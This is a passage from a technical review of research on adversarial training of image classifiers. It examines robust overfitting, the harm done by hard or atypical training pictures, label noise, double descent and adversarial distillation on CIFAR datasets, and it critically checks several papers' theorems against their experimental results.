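The comparison also uses the networks from the final training epoch, after robust overfitting. On CIFAR-100, robust overfitting lowers robust accuracy by several points but hardly changes clean accuracy, as Rice and colleagues found. Zhang, Hong and Zhao (2023), in *Memorization Weights for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training*, saw the same pattern in a network closely related to ResNet18.

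Robust overfitting could account for much of the eight-point drop in robust accuracy on typical pictures, if networks trained without the atypical ones overfit less. Early stopping would then recover much of that drop without removing any training examples, and comparing the networks at their best checkpoints would show how much of it remains. Robust overfitting is a poor explanation for the seven-point drop in clean accuracy, which makes that drop the more interesting result.

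Which examples count as typical may also depend on the kind of training. Xu and colleagues used scores from standard training. Li, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Privacy Effect of Data Enhancement via the Lens of Memorization*, computed memorisation scores for 5,000 random CIFAR-100 images under both standard and adversarial training, and found that the scores were generally higher under adversarial training.

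Their accuracy figures indicate roughly how large the shift is. Averaged over a whole training set, the memorisation score is roughly training accuracy minus test accuracy, because a test picture is one the network hasn't trained on. Each network trained on about 30,000 pictures.

| Dataset | Training | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Implied average memorisation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
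| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 100.0% | 92.8% | 0.07 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 99.2% | 82.2% | 0.17 |
| CIFAR-100 | Standard | 100.0% | 70.3% | 0.30 |
| CIFAR-100 | Adversarial | 99.5% | 51.3% | 0.48 |

A robust network must therefore memorise some pictures that a standard network can predict from the rest of their class. A typical set chosen with standard scores probably contains a few of these pictures. Including them would tend to hide a difference between the typical and atypical groups rather than create one, so it doesn't undermine Xu and colleagues' findings. However, their typical and atypical labels describe standard networks, while they tested robust ones.

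### Related results with other ways of choosing pictures

An exact replication would use the same scores and keep the training set size fixed. The closest studies select images differently and mainly use CIFAR-10, which has far fewer atypical images than CIFAR-100.

Ge, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Advancing Example Exploitation Can Alleviate Critical Challenges in Adversarial Training*, ranked pictures by a network's confidence in the correct label under attack, averaged over training, and then tested seven adversarial training methods. On the 30% of test pictures with the lowest confidence, clean accuracy ranged from roughly 44% to 68% depending on the method, while robust accuracy was always about 15%. On the 30% with the highest confidence, robust accuracy was about 77% to 85%. The low robust accuracy in the first group is expected because those pictures were selected for low confidence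 under attack. This selection does not explain the wide range of clean accuracy, which fits the view that methods differ in how much they learn to classify hard pictures correctly without becoming robust on them.

Ge and colleagues also changed the weight given to hard images without changing the number of training images. They trained with TRADES and, after the fiftieth epoch, raised the weight on its clean-accuracy term by 50% for only the 30% of training images with the lowest confidence. Accuracy on clean test images rose significantly, but robust overfitting became severe. Halving the weight instead reduced the overfitting but greatly lowered clean accuracy. The same changes on the most confident images had little effect. This is good evidence that fitting hard images raises clean accuracy and lowers robust accuracy, and a smaller training set can't be the cause. The experiment doesn't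 show which test images lose robustness.

*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* comes closer to the second half of Xu and colleagues' result. It uses groups of 60 networks, covering six training methods with ten random starts each, and tests every network at its most robust checkpoint. It calls a training image unlearnable if all 60 networks in a group misclassified it under attack, and learnable if all 60 classified it correctly. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, 5,217 images were unlearnable and 21,899 were learnable.

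The paper's next experiment replaced up to 20% of a set of learnable training pictures with unlearnable ones, keeping the total the same. As the share of unlearnable pictures grew, robust test accuracy fell further behind robust training accuracy, and robust overfitting became worse. Each swap also removed a useful picture, which may explain some of the fall in robust test accuracy, but the worsening overfitting suggests that the unlearnable pictures were themselves harmful.

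CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet also contained unlearnable pictures, although the swapping experiment covered only CIFAR-10. The number of unlearnable pictures depends heavily on the network, and on CIFAR-10 it ranged from 8,979 for a small MobileNet-V2 to 1,559 for a large Wide ResNet. A picture that harms a ResNet18 may therefore not harm a much larger network, and the results of Xu and colleagues may overstate the problem for today's most robust models.

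### Whether resemblance to another class causes the harm

The look-alike explanation can be tested by changing labels. If an unlearnable picture has the coarse features of an apple, giving it any label other than "apple" should impair the network's recognition of apples roughly as much as mislabelling a real apple would.

*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* shuffled the labels of all the unlearnable pictures and trained a ResNet-18 adversarially. The network reached almost 100% robust accuracy on those pictures with the shuffled labels, and its robust test accuracy followed the same curve as with the true labels. But shuffling the labels of the same number of learnable pictures did severe damage.

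Random labels did far less harm on unlearnable pictures than on learnable ones. This suggests that most unlearnable pictures lack strong coarse features of any class, and that the network fits them through details peculiar to each picture. A minority could still closely resemble pictures of another class. Unlearnable pictures also aren't the same set as Xu and colleagues' atypical ones, and CIFAR-100 has a hundred classes, which gives a picture more chances to resemble another class, as when a plate looks like an apple.

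The paper also reports that about 10% of CIFAR-10 test images lost their robustness between the best and last checkpoints of ordinary adversarial training. The last checkpoint still classified over 95% of these images correctly without an attack, but almost none at the full attack budget. Fitting details peculiar to certain training images seems to move the decision boundary closer to other images without moving it past them. This can explain a loss of robust accuracy on typical images, but not the fall in clean accuracy from 92% to 85%.

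Lee and colleagues offer a mathematical model in which both accuracies fall. It has $m$ normal examples and $n$ hard ones, in two equally common classes labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$:

- Normal examples have a robust feature, with average value $\eta y$, that is stronger than the attacker's budget $\epsilon$.
- Hard examples lack it. They have a "memorisation feature" instead, which is just as strong in training but weaker than the budget on new examples.
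- Adversarial training gives the two features weights in the ratio $m$ to $n$.

Lee and colleagues prove that adding hard examples to the training set lowers both clean and robust accuracy on normal test examples, while on hard test examples it raises clean accuracy and lowers robust accuracy. The proof looks like a derivation of what Xu and colleagues observed, but it assumes that memorised features are weak on new examples.

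It also depends on the classifier's bias, a constant $b$ added to every score. On a normal test example, the classifier's answer is the sign of

$$\frac{m}{m+n}\,x_0 + b,$$

up to a scaling of the first term, where $x_0$ is the robust feature. Adding hard examples shrinks the first term, so the bias has more say and causes more errors. If $b$ is zero, the answer is simply the sign of $x_0$, and adding hard examples changes nothing. The two classes are mirror images of each other, so zero would be the natural value for $b$.

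A small change to the model removes this dependence. The formulas for normal examples let the attacker alter only the robust feature. If the attacker may also alter the memorisation feature, which is zero on normal examples, robust accuracy with no bias becomes

$$\Phi\big(\eta - \epsilon(1 + n/m)\big),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. With $\eta = 2$ and $\epsilon = 1$, robust accuracy is 84% without hard examples and 69% with one hard example for every two normal ones. The network has learned to rely on a feature that normal examples don't have, and the attacker can add it to them. Clean accuracy stays at about 98% throughout.

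This version matches the CIFAR-10 pictures that lost only robustness. Hard examples would also lower clean accuracy only if they shared features with the normal examples of another class, as the plate does with the apple. The drop in clean accuracy that Xu and colleagues measured on CIFAR-100 is therefore the best evidence that such overlap is harmful, but the related experiments on CIFAR-10 have not reproduced it.

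## What happens when the hardest examples are removed or relabelled

If fitting hard examples makes a network less robust, leaving them out of training should make it more robust. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, found a hint of this in the timing of robust overfitting. They ranked the CIFAR-10 training images by average loss under attack throughout training and split them into ten groups. A ResNet-18 fitted the easiest group first. Late in training, its loss fell fastest on the harder groups while robust test error rose. The two could coincide without one causing the other, so a better test is to remove the hard images just before the network fits them.

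### Removing hard examples late in training

Lee and colleagues adversarially trained a Wide ResNet on all of CIFAR-10 for 90 epochs, then removed some images and trained on the rest for 20 more. They first cut the learning rate at epoch 100, which is when networks start to fit adversarially perturbed versions of the hard images. They measured an image's difficulty by its cumulative training error and tested the network's robustness with Adaptive Auto Attack, an efficient alternative to AutoAttack.

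| Pictures removed | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.19% | 51.80% |
| 5,000 hardest | 86.44% | 52.56% |
| 10,000 hardest | 84.70% | 53.36% |
| 10,000 easiest | 87.27% | 49.71% |

Removing the 10,000 hardest images from the training set raised the network's robust accuracy by 1.6 points and lowered its clean accuracy by 2.5 points. Removing the 10,000 easiest lowered robust accuracy by 2.1 points without lowering clean accuracy. The two reduced training sets are the same size, so size can't explain the difference. Feldman's long-tail argument would predict the loss of clean accuracy when the hardest images are removed.

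The gain has a limit. Robust accuracy rose until about 20% of the training set was gone, then started to fall.

### Removing them from the start

The networks in that experiment had already trained on the removed pictures 90 times. Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Data Quality Matters For Adversarial Training*, removed pictures before training began. They also removed equal numbers at random for comparison, a control that Xu and colleagues' experiment on atypical pictures lacked. Their measure of difficulty is the share of passes in which the network labels the attacked picture correctly,

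$$s(x) = \frac{1}{T}\,\big|\{t : f_t(x+\delta) = y\}\big|,$$

where $f_t$ is the network after pass $t$ and $T$ is the number of passes. Pictures with the lowest scores went first.

Dong, Liu and Shang found that removing the hardest 40% of CIFAR-10, 60% of CIFAR-100 or 50% of Tiny ImageNet lowered robust accuracy by less than 1%, whereas removing examples at random lowered it quickly. Removing only the very hardest images raised robust accuracy slightly on CIFAR-10, and on the other two datasets when they trained with TRADES.

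These figures come from each network's best checkpoint. Removal makes a bigger difference at the end of training, because it also reduces robust overfitting. On CIFAR-10, the overfitting disappeared once about 30% of the images were removed for PGD training, or about 50% for TRADES. It remained when images were removed at random.

However, early stopping seems to improve robust accuracy more than removing the hardest examples does. When Lee and colleagues left out the 5,000 hardest pictures from the start, final robust accuracy rose from 46.07% to 48.81%. Their ordinary network, trained on every picture, reached 51.80% at its best checkpoint.

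### Attack strength, class balance and budget

Testing only with a weaker attack such as PGD can hide the gain in robust accuracy from removing hard examples. When Lee and colleagues removed the 5,000 hardest CIFAR-10 images late in training, robust accuracy rose under Adaptive Auto Attack but fell from 56.44% to 56.18% under PGD. Earlier experiments by Dong, Liu and Shang may explain the difference. They found that hard images raised measured PGD accuracy more than AutoAttack accuracy, and that the gap between the two narrowed as those images were removed. They suspect that hard images from different classes lie so close together that fitting them distorts the loss surface that PGD climbs.

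Removing the hardest 10% of CIFAR-10 overall also changes the class balance, because the hard pictures are mostly birds, cats, deer, dogs and frogs. An ordinary adversarially trained network has a robust accuracy of 35.98% on those five classes and 67.62% on the other five. With TRADES, removing the hardest 10% overall raised robust accuracy from 54.08% to 54.64%, but removing the hardest 10% of each class raised it only to 54.22%. With three other measures of difficulty, removing 10% of each class left robust accuracy very slightly below the original. Part of the gain may therefore come from training on fewer cats and dogs, and the rest is too small to distinguish from chance without repeated runs.

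The gain also shrinks with the perturbation budget. The table shows Lee and colleagues' results for removing the hardest 10% of examples. It also includes the number of "unlearnable" images for ResNet-18 reported in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*.

| Budget | PGD training: all pictures / hardest 10% removed | TRADES: all pictures / hardest 10% removed | Unlearnable pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
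| 8/255 | 51.80% / 52.56% | 54.08% / 54.64% | 5,217 |
| 4/255 | 71.96% / 72.64% | 73.50% / 73.32% | 642 |
| 2/255 | 83.04% / 82.70% | 84.29% / 83.69% | 38 |

At 2/255, removal lowers robust accuracy with both methods. This may be because a ResNet-18 can learn almost every picture at that budget (last column), so it could have learned from nearly all of the 5,000 removed. The comparison is only indirect, because the first two columns come from a larger network.

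### Training on hard examples alone

When Lee and colleagues adversarially trained a network on only the 10,000 hardest pictures, it did worse than guessing under attack. Class imbalance doesn't explain this, because adversarial training on the hardest pictures also failed in a similar experiment by Liu and colleagues that used exactly 1,000 pictures from each class. Training on the easiest 10,000 produced no robust overfitting, and training on a random 10,000 produced the usual amount.

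Lee and colleagues repeated their version at smaller budgets, where the damage appears sooner than one might expect.

| Budget | Easiest 10,000: clean | Easiest 10,000: robust | Hardest 10,000: clean | Hardest 10,000: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.46% | – | 77.60% | – |
| 2/255 | 75.66% | 62.00% | 45.47% | 22.54% |
| 4/255 | 69.65% | 51.51% | 32.17% | 9.04% |
| 8/255 | 61.63% | 39.56% | 19.92% | 8.68% |

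Training against changes of just two brightness levels lowers clean accuracy by 3 points for the network trained on easy pictures and by 32 points for the one trained on hard pictures. Most of what a network learns from the hard pictures in standard training must therefore be detail that an attacker can erase with a tiny change.

Hard pictures can still help a robust network, though. Liu and colleagues trained on larger and larger sets, starting with the easiest pictures, and the extra data kept improving robust accuracy as long as they stopped training early.

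### Giving hard examples random labels

Few of the hardest CIFAR-10 pictures can have wrong labels. The whole training set contains an estimated 270 mislabelled pictures, which would make up less than 3% of the hardest 10,000 even if all of them were in that group. To test whether the correct labels help, Lee and colleagues gave random labels to the 5,000 hardest pictures and compared the result with leaving those pictures out. The table gives accuracy at the end of training.

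| The 5,000 hardest pictures | PGD training: clean | PGD training: robust | TRADES: clean | TRADES: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 86.82% | 46.07% | 84.83% | 46.69% |
| Random labels | 82.31% | 45.67% | 82.11% | 46.15% |
| Left out | 85.99% | 48.81% | 84.71% | 48.78% |

With PGD training, fitting these pictures lowers robust accuracy by 2.7 points if the labels are true and 3.1 points if they are random. Nearly all of the harm therefore comes from fitting the pictures, whether or not their labels are correct. This agrees with the label-shuffling test in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*.

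Clean accuracy, by contrast, rises by 0.8 points when the hard pictures are kept with their true labels and falls by 3.7 points when they are given random labels, compared with leaving them out. If the network fitted each hard picture only through details unique to that picture, wrong labels would not reduce accuracy on clean test pictures. The hard pictures must therefore share some features with the test set, but these features are too weak to remain useful under attack.

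On CIFAR-100, wrong labels could explain a much larger share of the unlearnable set. For ResNet-18, this set contains 6,867 pictures, and the estimated 2,900 wrong labels in the training set could account for more than 40% of them.

### Two theories of the harm from Lee and colleagues

Lee and colleagues first consider how strongly each example pulls on a simple classifier's parameters during training. For a correctly classified example at distance $d$ from the decision boundary, the pull is proportional to

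$$\sigma(-d) = \frac{1}{1+e^{d}},$$

and an attack of size $\epsilon$ reduces the distance to $d-\epsilon$. Their Theorem 2 compares a hard example at distance $d_1$ with an easy one at a larger distance $d_2$. It proves that the attack widens the gap between their pulls if $\epsilon$ is less than the average of the two distances.

With $d_1 = 1$, $d_2 = 4$ and $\epsilon = 1$, the attack raises the hard example's pull from 0.27 to 0.50 and the easy one's from 0.018 to 0.047. The gap grows from 0.25 to 0.45, but the ratio falls from about 15 to about 11, and in this model an attack always lowers the ratio. The theorem therefore doesn't show that an attack gives hard examples a larger *share* of the training signal. Better evidence comes from measurements on CIFAR-10, where a larger budget greatly increased the average error on the 10,000 hardest pictures and barely changed it on the 10,000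 easiest.

The second theory is their model of robust and memorisation features. In this model, every example also has many non-robust features, whose average strength $\beta\eta$ is below the perturbation budget. An attacker can reverse these features, so adversarial training gives them no weight. Adding hard examples lowers both clean and robust accuracy on normal test examples (Theorem 6). On hard test examples, it raises clean accuracy but lowers robust accuracy (Theorem 7).

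Both theorems require a non-zero bias term $b$. Lee and colleagues derive the weights from an optimisation that has no bias, then assume a non-zero one in the proofs, so the model doesn't determine the size of $b$.

Even a sizeable bias has little effect. With $\eta = 2$, $\epsilon = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, adding one hard example for every four normal ones lowers robust accuracy on normal examples by less than 0.2 percentage points. By comparison, removing the 10,000 hardest CIFAR-10 pictures, the same proportion, produced a gain of 1.6 points. If the attacker can also add the memorisation feature to normal examples, robust accuracy falls by about 7 points even without bias, so this attack probably explains the harm better than bias does.

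A weaker version of Theorem 7 still holds. With no bias and $\beta = 0.25$, the classifier guesses on hard test examples if the training set contains no hard examples. With one hard training example, it gets 69% clean and 31% robust accuracy on them, and adding more has no further effect.

### Weak signals and noisy labels

Hard examples can also do harm without any special feature. Liu and colleagues studied a linear classifier on two classes whose centres lie at distance $r$ on either side of a boundary, with noise of standard deviation 1 in every direction. A small $r$ makes examples hard because their signal is weak compared with the noise. They prove in Theorem 2 that robust error on the full range of test examples rises as the training examples get harder.

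The effect can be large. Suppose each example has 10,000 features and a classifier trains on 100 of them, either easy ($r = 10$) or hard ($r = 5$). Their formulas give roughly these accuracies on new easy examples, with the budget as a Euclidean distance:

| Training examples | No attack | Budget of 5 | Budget of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | almost 100% | 98% | 53% |
| Hard | almost 100% | 30% | 1% |

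Both classifiers appear perfect on clean inputs but make errors under adversarial attack. The one trained on hard examples has fitted more noise relative to signal, so its weights point further from the direction that separates the classes.

Liu and colleagues add a corollary that the gap between the two kinds of training always grows with the budget, but in the table it shrinks from 68 points to 52. Their proof assumes that the average test example of every kind stays on the correct side of the boundary under attack. They infer this from the classifier's ability to separate its training data under attack. The inference fails here because the classifier has fitted the noise in its training data and so separates that data by a much wider margin than new examples. The corollary holds for budgets small enough to satisfy the assumption.

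Their theorem for neural networks defines difficulty differently, as the variance of the label for a given picture, so it is really about ambiguous or wrong labels. It gives a lower bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the output can change as the input changes. The bound rises with the label variance, the budget, and how closely the network fits its training data.

Measurements on ResNet-18 are consistent with this. At a perturbation limit of 2/255, the estimated Lipschitz constant was 12 times higher after adversarial training on the 10,000 hardest pictures than on the 10,000 easiest, and at 8/255 it was 39 times higher. But these estimates are upper bounds, so the true constants could differ by much less.

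### Memorising noise

*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* explains the harm by what a network does with examples it can't learn properly. In its model, each input consists of several patches. One patch contains the signal and the others contain random noise. In most examples the signal is a feature $u$ that the network can use. In a few it is another feature, $v$, to which the network can't respond at all. Training then proceeds as follows:

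1. The network learns $u$, and its loss on the ordinary examples almost vanishes.
2. The loss on the few examples with $v$ stays high, so they drive nearly all the remaining updates.
3. Because the network can't use $v$, these updates strengthen its response to the noise in those examples' other patches.
4. An attacker can now add a memorised noise pattern to a new example and override $u$.

The paper proves that robust test error approaches zero if every training example has $u$, but stays at about one half or more if even a few have $v$. The second result holds when the number of examples with $v$ is between a fixed minimum and a limit that grows with the logarithm of the patch dimension.

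The result is weaker evidence about real training because it assumes that the attack used in training can change only the signal patch, while the attack at test time can change every patch. The network therefore never trains against the change that defeats it. Ordinary adversarial training attacks every pixel, which should make memorised noise harder to exploit.

The theory also requires the number of dimensions to be at least of the order of the square of the number of examples. The paper's simulation used 200 examples in 100 dimensions, far fewer dimensions than the theory requires, and robust test accuracy still collapsed as the share of examples with $v$ rose. The collapse evidently doesn't depend on extremely high dimensions.

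### Why a confident teacher can harm a small student

In adversarial distillation, a small student network learns to match the probabilities that a robust teacher network assigns to each class, rather than training on the recorded labels alone. This amounts to relabelling every picture, and the new labels from a more robust teacher can produce a less robust student.

The noise model suggests why. With two classes, suppose that the teacher gives the correct class probability $q$ and the student gives it probability $p$ under attack. If $z$ is the student's score for the correct class, the gradient of the distillation loss is

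$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z} = p - q.$$

On a picture that the student can't learn, $p$ starts near one half. If the teacher is also unsure, $q$ is near one half too, and there is almost nothing to correct. If the teacher classifies the picture correctly and confidently by recognising $v$, a feature the student can't use, then $q$ is close to 1. Training then pushes the student as hard as an ordinary label would, and the student can only respond by memorising noise.

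Experiments on CIFAR-10 fit this account well. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* compares two teachers across five distillation methods. The first has a robust accuracy of 66.10% and is very confident on unlearnable pictures, with an average entropy of 0.059 (complete uncertainty over ten classes would be 2.3). Its students finished with an average robust accuracy of 40.68%, after losing 7.2 points to robust overfitting. The second teacher is less robust, at 57.71%, and much less confident on these pictures, with an average entropy of 1.882. Its students averaged 50.59% and lost only 0.5 points.

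A teacher that is unsure about hard pictures may be less confident about all pictures, or differ from other teachers in other ways, so two further experiments examined the role of the unlearnable pictures. The first varied their share of the training set. A confident teacher's students overfitted more as that share grew, while an unsure teacher's students stayed stable even at 20%. The second varied the perturbation budget. At 2/255, where almost no picture is unlearnable, students of four different teachers all scored between 79% and 82%. At 8/255, they scored between 41.85% and 55.47%, and students did better the more uncertain their teacher was on unlearnable pictures.

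The teacher can also be an earlier-trained network of the same design as the student. Using an early checkpoint, saved when robust accuracy was highest, suppressed overfitting in the new student, while using the final, overfitted checkpoint made it worse.

### Whether difficulty belongs to the picture or to the network

Liu and colleagues treat difficulty as a property of the picture once the attack is fixed, because the network's design hardly affects how pictures rank by difficulty. Dong, Liu and Shang likewise found that rankings agree across three network designs and three training methods. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* concludes instead that whether a picture is unlearnable depends on the network, because far fewer pictures are unlearnable for larger networks.

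| Network | All 60 wrong | All 60 right | Mixed results |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V2 | 8,979 | 19,385 | 21,636 |
| ResNet-18 | 5,217 | 21,899 | 22,884 |
| Wide ResNet-28-10 | 1,697 | 19,610 | 28,693 |
| Wide ResNet-34-10 | 1,559 | 16,397 | 32,044 |

The paper attributes the shrinking first column to larger networks representing more robust features. This explanation is incomplete, because the second column, the number of pictures that all 60 copies get right, doesn't grow to match and is lowest for the largest network. Copies of larger networks disagree on more pictures, which shrinks both columns.

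Memorisation may also contribute. The counts come from testing each network's most robust checkpoint on training pictures. By that point, a large network may have memorised hard pictures that a small one has not yet fitted. Testing each picture on networks that never trained on it would separate the two explanations. On CIFAR-100 the set also shrinks, from 14,727 pictures for MobileNet-V2 to 1,652 for the smaller Wide ResNet. The figures printed for the larger Wide ResNet exactly repeat the CIFAR-10 results, which is probably a copying error.

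The two views are compatible if the order of difficulty depends mostly on the pictures and the attack, while how hard a picture must be before it can't be learned depends on the network. In that case, nearly all of the 1,559 pictures that the largest network fails to learn should be among the 8,979 that the smallest fails to learn, which would be easy to check.

The unlearnable pictures also can't be the only source of harm. Lee and colleagues used the smaller Wide ResNet in the table, for which only 1,697 pictures are unlearnable, yet robust accuracy kept improving until they had removed about 10,000. A ranking from one network may therefore be useful for training another, but neither the ranking nor the unlearnable set shows how many pictures to remove. Lee and colleagues consider the best cut-off impractical to find, and they soften each label in proportion to the picture's difficulty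 instead of removing hard pictures.

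## Competing explanations of robust overfitting

Removing enough hard examples from the training set reduces robust overfitting, so those examples must contribute to it. CIFAR-10 contains too few wrong labels for them to be the main cause. It is less clear why fitting correctly labelled examples should do harm, or whether hard examples are the main cause.

Liu and colleagues attribute robust overfitting to hard examples partly because of timing. They tracked the size of a ResNet-18's internal response to each CIFAR-10 picture during adversarial training. The response to easy pictures grew first, and the response to hard ones caught up late, while robust test error was rising. However, other things change at the same point in training, and each rival account explains the overfitting by a different one.

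### Labels that no longer match the attacked picture

Adversarial training alters a picture but keeps its label. Dong, Liu and Shang (2021) argue in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* that this creates label noise even in a perfectly labelled dataset. Suppose people would call a picture a cat 95% of the time and a dog 5% of the time. After an attack, the split might be 85% to 15%, but the training label is still "cat", with the same confidence as before.

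They define the label noise in a training set $D$ of $N$ pictures as

$$p_e(D) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\tilde y_i \neq y_i],$$

where $\tilde y_i$ is the recorded label and $y_i$ is the true one. The true label is a random draw from the picture's label distribution, such as the 85% and 15% above. The data quality $q(D)$ is the average probability that these distributions give to the recorded labels. An ordinary red apple raises it, and an apple-like plate lowers it.

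For the attacked version $D'$ of a clean training set, they prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$p_e(D') \;\ge\; \frac{\epsilon}{2}\,(1-q(D))\,\frac{\sigma_m}{L} \;-\; \frac{\epsilon^2}{4}\,\sigma_M \;-\; \sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}}.$$

Here $L$ bounds how fast the true label probability changes with the image, and $\sigma_m$ and $\sigma_M$ are the smallest and largest curvature of that probability. Dong, Liu and Shang conclude that label noise grows with the perturbation budget and shrinks as data quality improves.

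The theorem only partly supports this. The bound rises with the budget up to $\epsilon = (1-q)\sigma_m/(L\sigma_M)$ and then falls, so it gives little information about large budgets. It also requires $\sigma_m > 0$, so the label probability must curve in every direction, including those that change pixels without affecting what the picture shows. If every picture is unambiguous, $q$ is 1 and the bound guarantees no noise. On this account, ambiguous pictures should do most of the harm, which could explain why hard examples are harmful.

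The weakest point of this explanation is its reliance on the true label distribution, which nobody knows for an attacked photograph. At 8/255, most attacked pictures look unchanged to a person. Dong, Liu and Shang argue instead that an adversarially trained network's own probabilities are close to the true ones, and they prove an upper bound on the difference. But the bound depends on how many balls of about the attack's size are needed to cover the training pictures. If almost every CIFAR-10 picture needs its own ball, the bound at 95% confidence is above 4, although the difference can't exceed 1. Larger balls reduce the term that depends on the number of balls, but they add another that grows with their size.

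### Overfitting without an attacker in the training loop

The experiments are more convincing than the theorem. Dong, Liu and Shang used an adversarially trained network to perturb 5,000 random CIFAR-10 images once each, then trained a new network on the fixed perturbed images with standard training. With a perturbation budget of 16/255, the new network overfitted badly. Standard training did not cause overfitting on the original images, or on images with random noise of up to 80/255, a level chosen to make the test error similar.

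The noise control shows that damaging the pictures is not enough to cause robust overfitting, and that the changes must move the pictures towards other classes. It doesn't show that the pictures' true labels changed. An attack on a picture of a cat can add faint dog features that a network detects but a person doesn't, and the label "cat" would then mislead only the network.

In adversarial training, robust overfitting weakened as the perturbation budget shrank and as data quality rose. Dong, Liu and Shang estimated quality from the probabilities that several adversarially trained networks assigned to each image's recorded label, then kept the top-ranked images. The quality test adds little, though, because this selection is nearly the same as removing hard examples.

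If mismatched labels cause the problem, better labels should cure it. Dong, Liu and Shang trained one network adversarially, then trained a second on the labels

$$\lambda\, f(x';T) + (1-\lambda)\,\tilde y,$$

where $f(x';T)$ is the first network's probabilities for the attacked picture $x'$. A temperature $T$ above 1 spreads these probabilities more evenly over the classes, and $\lambda$ sets how far they replace the recorded label. The tuned version chooses both values to fit attacked validation pictures as well as possible, while the fixed version uses $T=2$ and $\lambda=0.5$. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack at the best checkpoint and the last.

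| Dataset | Recorded labels: best / last | Fixed soft labels: best / last | Tuned soft labels: best / last |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 47.35% / 41.42% | 48.76% / 46.33% | 49.05% / 48.80% |
| CIFAR-100 | 24.79% / 19.75% | 25.77% / 23.58% | 26.36% / 26.24% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 17.20% / 15.40% | 17.86% / 17.18% | 18.29% / 18.39% |

Training with the tuned labels nearly eliminates robust overfitting without removing any images, which is strong evidence that fitting the recorded labels too exactly is part of the problem. It is weaker evidence for the mismatch explanation, because with soft labels the network also no longer has to fit hard images confidently.

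### Double descent

In standard training, test error sometimes falls, rises and then falls again, a pattern called double descent. This usually requires a lot of label noise. Rice and colleagues thought robust overfitting was a separate phenomenon because robust test error kept rising for as long as they trained.

Dong, Liu and Shang trained networks adversarially for much longer, with a constant learning rate. On CIFAR-10, the robust test error of a fairly large Wide ResNet fell, rose, and then fell again over about 1,000 epochs. The error of a medium-sized network fell and then rose, while that of a small network fell throughout. Standard training on noisy labels shows the same dependence on network size, so they interpret robust overfitting as the early part of a double descent.

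The resemblance is suggestive, but it doesn't identify the source of the noise. Memorising hard images could produce the same curve. The second fall also did not appear within 1,000 epochs under the usual schedule, which cuts the learning rate in steps. Dong, Liu and Shang suspect that the very small learning rate delays it. For ordinary adversarial training, stopping early therefore remains far more practical than waiting for the second fall.

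### Features shared between classes

Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, propose that adversarial training first teaches a network to use features shared between classes and later teaches it to ignore them. Wheels, for example, help the network rule out cats and frogs, but they also raise its output for "truck" when the picture shows a car. Once the training loss is low, this output for "truck" makes the loss harder to reduce further. The network comes to depend on features of one class only, which leaves it with less evidence to use under attack.

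To measure this, they multiplied each feature in the network's last layer by its weight for the correct class. They averaged these products over the attacked test images of each class and computed the cosine similarity between every two classes. Their score is the sum of the positive similarities, which can reach 90 for ten classes. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the score was 16.7 after 10 epochs, 25.6 at the best checkpoint and 9.0 at the end. The average similarity between two classes therefore fell from about 0.28 to 0.10 during robust overfitting.

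The late drop also appeared on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, with an $\ell_2$ budget, and in a vision transformer. It nearly vanished when the perturbation budget was 2/255 and when the network trained on a teacher's soft labels. Robust overfitting was also mild or absent in both cases.

The correlation is consistent, but Wei and colleagues didn't test whether preserving the shared features would also preserve robustness. The score alone doesn't determine robustness, because robust accuracy was higher at the end of training (42.5%) than after 10 epochs (36.9%), even though the score was much lower by then.

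Their theory has a larger problem. It describes three classes, each with one feature of its own and one shared with each other class. All active features have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. A linear classifier gives weight $w_1$ to a class's own feature and $w_2$ to its shared ones. Working through their formulas, the classifier drops the shared features entirely when the budget exceeds

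$$\epsilon_0 = \frac{1}{2}\Big(\mu - \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi}}\Big).$$

Wei and colleagues prove that the shared features would still have helped, but their proof compares the correct class with one wrong class at a time. With $\mu = \sigma = 1$ and a budget of 0.25, which is above the threshold of 0.22, giving the shared features the same weight as the others raises the chance that the correct class outscores a given wrong class from 69% to 76%. A correct answer requires outscoring both wrong classes, and the chance of that falls from 69% to 63%, so in this example the classifier is more accurate without the shared features.

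The model also doesn't reproduce the sequence of events. If $w_2$ starts at zero, gradient descent either raises it steadily to its final value or leaves it at zero, so it never rises and then falls. The classifier trains on the whole distribution rather than a limited sample, so it has no training set to overfit. The measurements on real networks therefore support this account much better than the theorems do.

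### What shared features have to do with look-alikes

The apple-like plate is an extreme case of a picture with shared features. Xu and colleagues' explanation implies that a network fits the label "plate" by treating round, red shapes as more plate-like. The network could also fit the label by giving those shapes less weight. It would then rely on narrower evidence for apples, such as a stalk, which an attacker could more easily disguise.

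Harmful atypical examples could speed up the loss of shared features. But Wei and colleagues can explain this loss without them, since ordinary cars and trucks also share wheels. Removing the harmful examples and measuring the similarity score again would show how much of the drop in that score they cause.

*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* concludes that robust overfitting leaves useful features intact and only shrinks the margin around test images, because nearly all the images that lose robustness are still classified correctly without an attack. This evidence does not establish that the features are intact, since a network that had stopped using a car's wheels could still classify an unaltered car correctly from its roof alone.

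### Examples with small losses

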